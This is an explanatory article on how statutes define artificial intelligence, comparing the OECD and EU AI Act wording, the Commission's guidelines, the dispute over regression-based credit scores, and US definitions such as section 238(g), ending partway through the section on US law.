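# How the legal definition of artificial intelligence determines what gets regulated

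## What does a definition do in a law?

The definition of artificial intelligence in a statute or regulation determines which software and machines the rest of the text covers. The US Congress first defined the term in 2018, in the annual defence act, according to a timeline in a handbook from Aspen Digital, a technology policy group. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a non-binding definition that legislators have copied and adapted since. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a version of it. A company whose product falls outside a law's definition has no obligations under that law, however dangerous the product may be, though older laws on discrimination, privacy or unsafe goods may still apply.

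### The order of the questions

To find out what an AI law requires of a company, a lawyer works through the text in a fixed order. The lawyer checks first whether the product meets the law's definition of AI, then whether an exemption applies, and then whether a companion term also applies. A companion term is a second defined term, such as "high-risk" or "deployer", that narrows or widens the law's reach. The last step is to identify the company's duties, which may include testing, record-keeping, human oversight or notice to the people affected.

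The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give an e-mail spam filter as an example of a system that meets the AI Act's definition. People label a set of e-mails as spam or not spam, and the software learns from the labels how to sort new ones. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, but this exemption doesn't cover an ordinary company's spam filter. The exemption's boundary is itself hard to draw because, as an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog points out, national security is hard to tell from public security.

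The lawyer next checks whether the spam filter is "high-risk". A checklist on the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page starts from the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider names in its documentation. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in certain sensitive areas, though some uses in those areas are exempt. Sorting spam meets neither condition, so the filter's maker has no high-risk duties even though the filter is an AI system.

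The answer changes if the same learning technique is used on university applications, because its purpose now falls within education, which is among the sensitive areas, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The duties for those areas begin in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

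The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to carry no duties under the Act, as is the case for the spam filter. More generally, Aspen Digital says that the terms used alongside "AI" in a law often matter more than the definition of AI itself in determining who has obligations and when.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers were arguing about definitions of this sort well before anyone tried to regulate AI. In the standard example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that any general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. Logic cannot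 settle those cases, so somebody has to decide them, and to decide well they need some idea of what the rule ought to achieve.

A stricter definition can shrink the penumbra but give odd results, as an example from Hart shows. Suppose a judge takes the ordinary car as the model for "vehicle" and picks out three of its features: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. If the judge treats those features as the word's whole meaning, the rule bans an electric toy car from the park but allows a bicycle.

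A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things the law has no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses things the law does have reason to regulate. Both judgments depend on the law's purpose. Allowing bicycles is not a gap in the park rule if the rule exists to keep the park quiet, but it is a bad one if the rule exists to protect small children from collisions. Likewise, nobody can call a definition of AI too wide or too narrow without first settling which harms the law is meant to prevent.

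The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller took this much further. In his reply, which Schauer (2008) retells in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule forbade this without asking what the rule was for, even though a truck is clearly a vehicle. Schauer accepts that a rule's words can conflict with its purpose, but he maintains that the words still have a meaning of their own. Fuller's example is puzzling only because the truck is a vehicle. A plan to plant a bed of poppies would have raised no such puzzle, since nobody would call poppies vehicles.

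This dispute has practical consequences for AI law, because a company has to work out whether the law applies before it sells a product, and it has little to go on but the words. The European Commission warns against applying the EU definition "mechanically" and says that no exhaustive list of what it covers or excludes is possible. It thus officially accepts that the definition has what Hart called a penumbra. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

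### What a good legal definition needs

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) set out six requirements for a legal definition and graded existing definitions of AI against them. Four of the requirements come from higher-ranking law or from the need for a law to work, and the other two come from good drafting practice. A later version of the paper also covers the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

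| Requirement | What it demands | Where it comes from | Schuett's grade for definitions of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that do not need regulation, given the law's aim | Proportionality | Fail: programs that play games also pursue goals |
| Not under-inclusive | Take in the cases that do need it | Effectiveness | Fail: if AI must achieve its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians is not AI |
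| Precise | Make it possible to tell clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty in the EU, the vagueness doctrine in the US | Fail: many definitions lean on "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning |
| Understandable | Let people without expert knowledge apply it, at least in principle | The same two doctrines | Debatable: the term seems intuitive, but films and novels mislead |
| Practicable | Allow a check with little effort, on information people normally have | Good legislative practice | Debatable: no court could run a conversation test for intelligence in every case |
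| Flexible | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice | Pass: some definitions are decades old and still usable |

Schuett concludes from this that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set a law's scope, and should instead name the risky techniques, uses and capabilities. Schuett concedes that the grades are subjective. Several of the graded definitions also come from computer scientists and philosophers who never meant them for a statute.

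Courts regularly interpret vague words in laws, but Schuett argues that "AI" is much vaguer than most, and that leaving the term to the courts only changes who must solve the problem. The EU did define AI, but Schuett calls the term in the 2021 draft an "empty shell" because the draft's actual scope was set by an annex of techniques and another of high-risk uses.

This last reply is largely right about the draft, but it weakens the case against defining AI. If the companion terms narrow the law's scope more than the definition does, an over-inclusive definition does limited harm. A chess program might meet the definition, for example, but the high-risk rules wouldn't apply to it because chess is not a high-risk use. Under-inclusion is more serious because the definition is applied first. Software that falls outside it is never tested against the companion terms, however sensitive its use,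 unless the law covers it in some other way. The AI Act does this with a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that brings a thing under a law. AI laws and bills use four main kinds, often in combination.

A law can define AI by technique, meaning how the software is built, or by function, meaning what it does. The Commission's 2021 draft used technique, listing programming approaches in an annex. The OECD's 2019 definition used function. It covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and named no technique.

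Another possible trigger is the kind of decision a system affects, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a flat. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, took this approach. Its term, "automated decision system", covers both AI and simpler software. Aspen Digital observes that this definition needed no update when ChatGPT led other drafters to revise theirs.

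Finally, there is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes thresholds of this kind as an established pattern in wealthy countries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a quantity is compared with a set value and anything above that value gets more scrutiny. Lawmakers use a countable quantity as a stand-in for danger, which is hard to measure.

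*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives the main reasons to prefer a technical trigger even though techniques change fast. A technical fact is objective and measurable, so companies can tell whether the law applies to them, and regulators can step in before a harmful system exists. The paper also warns that such triggers can burden harmless uses and create loopholes. It argues that they should be used only where a technology-neutral rule is impractical, the risk is severe and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

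Definitions based on technique or training compute depend on how a system was made, while those based on function or the decision affected depend on what it does. Biotechnology lawyers debate the same distinction as process versus product.

### Rules, formulas and learned models

To apply a technique trigger one has to know how the software works, and three cases come up again and again.

In software built on hand-written rules, a programmer writes out every step, so each output can be traced to a line that a person wrote. For example, the rules might pay one amount to a household that has two children and earns less than a certain sum, and a different amount to any other household.

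Logistic regression is a statistical formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, such as a borrower failing to repay. An analyst chooses the inputs, say the number of missed payments and the years at the current address. A fitting procedure then works through past loans and finds the weight for each input that best matches what happened. Suppose it arrives at

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years at address)

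and the formula turns z into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Someone with three missed payments and four years at the address gets z = −1, which is a 27 per cent chance of default. A fourth missed payment would raise it to 45 per cent. The whole thing fits on a postcard, and a clerk could work it out by hand. But no person chose the 0.8; it came from data.

Machine learning covers methods that derive their rules from data in this way, so logistic regression is technically a simple example. Lawmakers usually have larger models in mind. A neural network may contain billions of weights, and no one can tell from reading them why it gave a particular answer. There is no natural break between logistic regression and a neural network of that size, so a law that separates them has to choose where to draw the line.

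### Models and systems

The distinction between an AI model and an AI system also decides who has the duties. An AI model is the trained mathematical function, which developers store as numbers called weights. An AI system is the working software or machine that people use, and it may contain one or more models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and proposes a workable test for today's neural networks. Under this test, the trained weights and their architecture (the plan of how the calculations fit together) are part of the model. The interface, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and any database the chatbot consults are part of the system but not the model.

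The boundary between a model and a system built on it has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese AlienChat dispute, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led it to produce the material. The AI Act likewise places different obligations on the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it, which may be separate companies.

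### Five test systems

Definitions are easier to judge when applied to specific examples. These five differ in technique, use and size, and each fits poorly with at least one kind of trigger.

1. A benefits calculator that a welfare office runs on hand-written rules. It has learned nothing from data, yet one wrong rule can cut the income of every household it touches.

2. A credit score from logistic regression, much like the postcard formula above, which a bank uses to grant or refuse loans.

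3. A machine-learning tool that ranks job applicants, with a human signing off on the result. The European Commission treats a ranking that people go on to evaluate as a recommendation, and one that takes effect automatically as a decision. How much the signature is worth depends on whether the person reads the applications or only the ranking.

4. A large general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots, which took an enormous amount of computation to train. Considered alone, it has no particular purpose and decides nothing about anyone until somebody builds a system around it.

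5. A small model specialised in biological sequences, which learned from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text and needed far less computation. It makes no decisions about people. The worry is what someone might design with its help.

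## Which systems do the OECD and EU definitions cover?

The OECD and the EU define an AI system in almost the same words, but the EU's definition covers fewer systems. The shared wording is broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary software. The EU narrows it in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. The European Commission narrows it further in its guidelines, which exclude some methods that a statistician would call machine learning. Logistic regression, the method behind many credit scores, may be one of them.

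### The OECD's 2019 and 2023 wordings

OECD members revised their 2019 definition in 2023. They treated the change as urgent, partly because of generative AI and partly because they wanted the EU and Japan, which were developing their own policies, to use a matching definition. The OECD explained the reason for each edit in a post on its policy site.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
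|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Some objectives come from rules or training data, and nobody states them |
| No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input matters to how a system works, and includes both rules and data |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Generative AI should clearly be inside |
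| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, and the old phrase could suggest that a single system's autonomy goes up and down |

The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits a chess program, whose developers tell it to win, better than it fits a chatbot. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, so nobody programs its objectives directly. Similarly, a self-driving car's programmers may tell it to obey traffic rules, but the purpose of those rules, protecting lives, appears nowhere in the code. Both kinds of objective now count as implicit. The OECD still traces every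 system's objectives to a person who began its development.

Adding "content" to the list of outputs changed less, because the 2019 wording arguably already covered image generators. The OECD regards generated text and images as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, all of which were already on the list.

The verb "infers" has turned out to matter most. Engineers use "inference" for running a trained model, as when a neural network takes in the pixels of a photograph and produces a label, and the OECD's post explains the word this way. A 2024 OECD memorandum, summarised in the OECD's *What is AI?*, gives it a wider sense, in which to "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to building the system, when a model is derived from data or other input. The wider sense is needed because nearly every program computes an output from an input, so if running a program were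 enough, even a pocket calculator would count as inferring.

The OECD counts symbolic systems as AI, as well as systems that learn from data. In a symbolic system, the software reasons with knowledge that people have written down. The OECD's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, but it found good moves largely by looking ahead through possible continuations.

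*What is AI?* concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum. It also warns that simple systems can still be risky, although they may be easier to check. Legislators may therefore need extra criteria to narrow the definition for a particular use. That position is reasonable for a body that issues no binding rules, but it leaves the difficult task of drawing a line to legislators who copy the wording into a statute.

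### Article 3(1) of the AI Act

The EU copied the OECD's 2023 wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments, but treated autonomy and adaptiveness differently. The OECD mentions them in a separate sentence about how AI systems vary, so that sentence doesn't exclude any system. Article 3(1) of the AI Act includes both in the definition. The European Commission therefore treats autonomy as a necessary condition, and splits the definition into seven elements.

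| Element of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Any computing hardware and software, even quantum or biological | No software |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | The system produces some output by itself | Tools that a person operates by hand throughout |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning during use is optional | Nothing |
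| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode, or that an observer can deduce from behaviour | Almost nothing |
| "infers ... how to generate outputs" | Developers built the system with AI techniques | Software that only carries out rules written by people, and several disputed methods |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories, some of which ordinary software also produces | Little, perhaps software that only displays data |
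| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The system affects objects, data or other software | Little |

The autonomy condition is less demanding than it sounds. If a clerk types in an applicant's details and the software produces a recommendation, the Commission considers the software independent enough, because nobody specified that particular output. When a system falls outside the definition, it is therefore almost always because it doesn't meet the inference condition.

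Recital 12 of the EU AI Act says that the capability to infer covers both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". It names two kinds of technique that make this possible, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from knowledge people have encoded. It also says that the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

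The Commission takes "infers how to" to refer mainly to the building phase. On this reading, the benefits calculator infers nothing, because people wrote every rule in it. Scoring an applicant with the credit-score formula takes only arithmetic, but the formula's weights came from past loans, so it is a model derived from data. The recital's wording therefore excludes the calculator and covers the credit score. The Commission's guidelines support excluding the calculator but cast doubt on covering the credit score.

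### What the Commission puts inside and outside

The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, and the formal version dates from 29 July 2025. Under them, the EU definition covers every main type of machine learning. The Commission's examples include fraud detectors that learn from labelled transactions, software that groups chemical compounds to find possible drugs, and a robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error.

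The definitions also cover expert systems, which are programs that store specialists' knowledge as facts and rules and draw conclusions from them. The Commission mentions early programs for medical diagnosis, which inferred a likely illness from a patient's symptoms without having learned from data.

The Commission excludes what it calls basic data processing from the EU definition, such as a database search for last month's customers, a standard spreadsheet, or a dashboard that charts sales by region without recommending anything. It also excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax, which looks several moves ahead, assuming the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula.

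The Commission also excludes simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's, or one that estimates how long a customer complaint will take to resolve from the mean of past complaints. The last exclusion, for mathematical optimisation, covers machine learning that speeds up weather simulations or helps a satellite allocate bandwidth. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression under this exclusion.

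### Where the exclusions conflict

The line between expert systems and heuristics is hard to defend. People write the rules for both, and both can reach conclusions nobody wrote down in advance, as a chess program does when it finds a move. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI, yet minimax is a search method. The Commission notes that the chess program needs no prior learning from data, but neither does an expert system. It also notes that heuristics may lack adaptability, but Article 3(1) makes adaptability optional. Deep Blue, the OECD's example of symbolic AI, used a form of minimax, so it appears to fall outside the EU's version of the same definition.

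Expert systems are not clearly covered either. In a later passage on predictions, the Commission refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic programs it has already counted as AI.

The Commission suggests a different kind of test in paragraph 42, where many years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Article 3(1) doesn't mention age, and expert systems for diagnosis date from the 1970s. A technique that derives models from data still does so after banks have used it for years.

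Paragraph 49 of the guidelines excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically relies on machine learning. Read literally, this excludes a large neural network that predicts tomorrow's temperature no better than last week's average does. A company would have to compare its product with a simple rule to find out whether the law applied, and the law would not apply if the product performed no better. The wording doesn't limit the exclusion to averages and similar baselines, but all the examples in the guidelines are of that kind, so a sensible regulator would probably exclude only those.

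The Commission also treats prediction unevenly. It excludes a machine-learning model that predicts network traffic for a satellite but includes one that predicts electricity use from smart meters and weather forecasts. It justifies the satellite exclusion partly by saying that such systems adjust themselves to run more efficiently and do not adjust their decision-making "in an intelligent way". This brings back an undefined idea of intelligence that the seven elements had avoided.

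The Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. If these are examples of the excluded systems, every regression model falls outside the Act. If they are examples of the established methods that an excluded system speeds up, a tool for accelerating a regression is excluded but a bank's credit score is not. The remark about long use favours the wider exclusion, while the weather and satellite examples favour the narrower one. Strictly speaking, logistic regression is a statistical model rather than an optimisation method, though analysts use optimisation to fit its weights.

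The wider exclusion also conflicts with other parts of the guidelines. The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. Four paragraphs later, it defines basic data processing as following fixed, human-programmed rules with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. A regression fitted to past loans involves both modelling and learning, and it learns from past cases paired with the correct answer, like the spam filter the Commission gives as an example.

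These exclusions make more sense as a judgment that some methods are too simple or familiar to need regulating. That may be good policy, but Article 3(1) contains no test of complexity, and a court that starts from the statute would have little reason to add one.

### Credit scores and insurance premiums

The ambiguity matters most in finance because Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Lenders and insurers often use regression for these tasks. If regression does not count as AI, the Act may not cover many of the systems that the list was meant to include.

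In May 2026, the Commission published a second set of guidelines for consultation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must meet Article 3(1) before its use matters, and "not every software application or automated decision-making system" does so. The draft's example of a high-risk credit system turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a number to support a decision on a consumer loan or a mortgage. The postcard formula could do the same with different inputs, but the draft does not say whether such a formula would count as AI. For doubts about where a system begins and ends, it refers readers to the definition guidelines. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

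In the draft, only some credit and insurance uses are high-risk. Scoring people for a mortgage or a phone contract is high-risk, but deciding on holiday loans or premium credit cards is not. Scoring companies and pricing car insurance are also excluded. The life insurance systems that the Commission considers high-risk include one that uses mortality tables to estimate each applicant's chance of death. Actuaries have used such tables for centuries, so the Commission does not seem to treat a method's long use as a reason to exclude a system here.

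The European Banking Federation and other industry bodies raised the problem early, in their *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024). The statement pointed out that lenders build credit scores mostly with traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees, and asked that the new law not disrupt them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the guidelines were late because Commission departments disagreed about this kind of technique. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower reading. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, has also warned the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, against a definition that captures long-established statistical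 methods.

Leaseurope argues that regression models are deterministic, interpretable and unchanged after deployment. In April 2026 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) wrote to several EU institutions that insurers have used generalised linear models since the 1980s and that these models are not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). Generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, add up weighted inputs and pass the total through a fixed function. Generalised additive models are more flexible because they can replace a weight with a curve.

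EIOPA asked legislators to explicitly exclude both kinds when humans supervise them. AAE (2026), the association of Europe's actuarial bodies, backed the request, arguing that these techniques lack the opacity and autonomy the high-risk rules were meant to address.

Most of these arguments are weak under Article 3(1). Adaptiveness is optional, so a model can qualify without changing after deployment. Giving the same output every time for the same input doesn't distinguish a model from AI either, since many neural networks do that. For autonomy, the Commission requires only that a system produce an output nobody specified exactly, which a pricing model does for each customer.

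The industry's best argument is interpretability. An auditor can read the weight on "years at current address" and ask whether it penalises young people or recent migrants, which is much harder with a neural network. This is a reason for lighter duties, in line with the OECD's remark that simple systems may be easier to check, but it does not show that the model fails to infer. The Commission says it listed credit scoring because a bad score can shut people out of loans, housing or electricity, especially through discrimination, and a regression fitted to biased lending records can have the same effect.

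Soon after the Commission published its guidelines, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression falls within the definition and that the Commission had left developers, enforcers and affected people without clear help.

According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), the exclusion could remove from the Act many systems that would otherwise have been high-risk, though market authorities and courts might not follow it. EIOPA thought the guidelines could make the Act's effect on insurance "more proportionate and targeted" than people had first expected.

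More than a year later, specialists were still unsure which reading was right. DAV (2026), the German actuaries' association, found considerable room for interpretation on regression. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) reports continuing uncertainty among practitioners and regulators. It builds two realistic credit-scoring workflows and looks for inference at each stage. This is a better method than asking about "logistic regression" in the abstract, because a working credit score involves several steps. Before fitting the formula, analysts often group values such as income into bands, a step called binning. If an algorithm chooses the bands from the data, the system has already derived something from data before the regression begins.

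The exclusion would also apply outside finance, because paragraph 42 concerns a technique and mentions no industry. An employer that ranks applicants with a logistic regression, or a university that uses one to sort applications, could rely on the same sentence.

Two other rules limit the dispute's practical effect for now. Credit systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so the dispute mainly concerns new and rebuilt systems. EU data-protection law also restricts automated decisions about people, whether or not AI makes them. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated only a probability and left the lending decision to a bank. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* recounts, the Court held that producing the probability is itself an automated decision if the bank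 "draws strongly on" it. A borrower with a regression-based score can therefore have rights under data-protection law even if the AI Act does not apply. But those rights concern individual decisions and do not replace the Act's duties to test and document a system before anyone uses it.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

As in the spam filter example, most duties depend on a companion term or a specified use. Chatbots, for instance, must disclose that they are machines. One duty, in Article 4, applies more generally. It requires the providers of any AI system, and the organisations that use it in their work ("deployers"), to promote "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge that their staff need to use the system sensibly. The Commission overlooks this duty when it states that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements.

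The AI literacy duty was already light, and legislators reduced it further in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

The regulation did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), despite EIOPA's request for an explicit exclusion. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with every alteration marked, shows that the only changes to Article 3 were a rewritten definition of "safety component" and new definitions for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger firms.

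Being a "safety component" is one of the routes into the high-risk category. Legislators feared that the old definition brought in systems with no real bearing on safety. Under the new one, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify. For example, a system that learns when people arrive and sends empty lifts to busy floors is not a safety component if a fault would only make people wait longer, but a system that recognises a person in the doorway and stops the lift doors from closing is a safety component.

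The same regulation also widened the Act by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Cooley, a law firm, notes that a provider can breach the ban without intending such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. This ban, too, applies only to systems that meet the definition of AI, so someone who makes the same picture by hand in ordinary editing software does not breach it, though they may break other laws.

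### Two Bulgarian cases

The Court of Justice may have to interpret the AI Act in two cases from the Sofia District Court. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes the first, in which a telecoms company, Yettel Bulgaria, sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of charges was automated decision-making under Article 86 of the Act. That article gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on certain high-risk AI systems.

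The Bulgarian court referred seventeen questions in November 2024, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). It asks whether a customer may learn which algorithm produced a bill and whether a judge may demand the source code, but not whether billing software is an AI system. Its questions use "artificial intelligence" and "automated decisions" interchangeably, although an automated decision does not necessarily involve an AI system under Article 3(1). For example, software that multiplies minutes by a tariff and adds a cancellation fee follows rules that people wrote, even if the customer cannot tell how it calculated the bill.

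The second case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers. A court-appointed expert prepared a report using software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and checked the calculations against professional experience. The first of ten questions is whether such a program is high-risk under the heading for AI that assists judicial authorities. EU Law Radar thinks a literal reading would exclude it, because an expert is not a judicial authority and the software did actuarial arithmetic, not legal interpretation. EU Law Radar adds that bias and errors could affect the judgment regardless of who ran the software. The Court would need to know how the program works before deciding whether Article 3(1) applies, since automated outcomes alone are not enough.

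Both cases were still pending in late May 2026, when *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) argued that neither could yet succeed under Article 86. No ruling in either case has come to light since. The Court could decide both without interpreting the definition, for example by holding that Article 86 did not yet apply. A dispute over a regression-based credit score would test the definition much more directly.

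### How four of the test systems fare

The benefits calculator is outside the EU definition because welfare officials wrote all its rules. Deciding who receives essential public benefits is a high-risk use under Annex III, but Annex III applies only to systems that meet the definition. If the office rebuilt the calculator as an expert system, with a reasoning engine that combined stored rules, the Act could apply even if every household received the same payment as before. The OECD definition comes closer to covering the original calculator because it allows for objectives implicit in hand-written rules and for manually built models.

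**The credit score** falls within the OECD definition, which covers both simple and complex systems. Its status in the EU is unsettled. The better reading of Article 3(1) and recital 12 is that it is an AI system, because its weights come from data, and it would then be high-risk. A bank that relies on paragraph 42 to argue otherwise has some support from the Commission, but a court may disagree.

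**The job-applicant ranking tool** is an AI system under both definitions, unless its maker used a regression and relies on the same disputed paragraph. It is also high-risk in the EU, despite the human signature. The European Commission says in the draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which a tool that scores candidates on their personal histories will normally do.

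A **large general-purpose model** is not an AI system by itself under either definition, because it is a component of one. The EU regulates it separately as a general-purpose AI model. Once a company adds an interface and offers it as a chatbot, the result is an AI system and may be high-risk. The European Commission proposes to treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule those uses out. Ruling them out in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested the opposite.

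## How do US laws and bills define AI?

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's AI Act, so it has no single legal definition of AI. Each law or bill has its own definition, usually copied from an earlier one. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the full edition of Aspen Digital's handbook, traces nearly all of them to four originals: the 2018 defence act, the OECD's definition, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the EU's term for general-purpose AI, which has influenced the American laws on frontier models.

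The defence act and the OECD use capability definitions, which describe what a system can do, such as learn or infer. The Algorithmic Accountability Act uses a decision definition, which covers software if its output affects a decision about a person, whatever technique the software uses.

Exact wording has mattered more in federal law since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended federal courts' general practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so Aspen Digital goes a little too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave defining AI to agencies. Congress gave an agency that power when it first defined AI. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that the defence act supplied a working definition but also told the Secretary of Defense to produce another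 within a year.

### Section 238(g): five descriptions in one definition

That working definition is in section 238(g) of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. The definition contains five descriptions, and a system that meets any one of them counts as AI.

| Limb | Operative words | What the limb depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works in unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or can "learn from experience" | Independence, or learning |
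| 2 | "solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action" | The kind of task |
| 3 | "designed to think or act like a human" | Resemblance to people |
| 4 | "a set of techniques, including machine learning", for approximating "a cognitive task" | Technique |
| 5 | "designed to act rationally" | Pursuit of goals |

The definition's breadth suited its purpose. Dalton explains in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a chapter of the same handbook, that the Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for planning and budgeting, and a senior official with authority over all its AI projects. If the definition was too broad, the official had a few more projects to coordinate, but nobody outside the department had new duties.

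The same breadth causes problems in a regulatory law. Dalton thinks the fourth limb could cover basic statistical models and even rule-based software, and points out that the text doesn't specify how much human oversight is "significant". The second and third limbs also rely on a comparison with people. Adding a column of figures was a human cognitive task for centuries, so section 238(g), read literally, could cover a spreadsheet.

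The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 nevertheless refers to the 2018 definition, as does a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget on how federal agencies use AI. Adams and colleagues call these references incorrect because Congress had adopted a newer definition by then. The 2018 definition, in section 238(g), is still in force, so "unsuitable" may be more accurate. Civilian agencies now have to use a definition that Congress wrote to organise military spending when they decide which of their software is AI.

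In June 2026 a member of the House proposed adding a definition of "artificial general intelligence" to section 238. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines the term as AI systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence and self-improvement. The amendment would keep section 238's five-part definition of AI and base the new term on it.

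### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

The newer federal definition comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates AI research across defence and civilian agencies. The definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", and omits the older definition's comparisons with human thought.

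Congress then added a sentence of its own. AI systems use inputs from machines and people to do three things:

- sense their surroundings, whether physical or virtual;
- turn what they sense into models by automated analysis;
- "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

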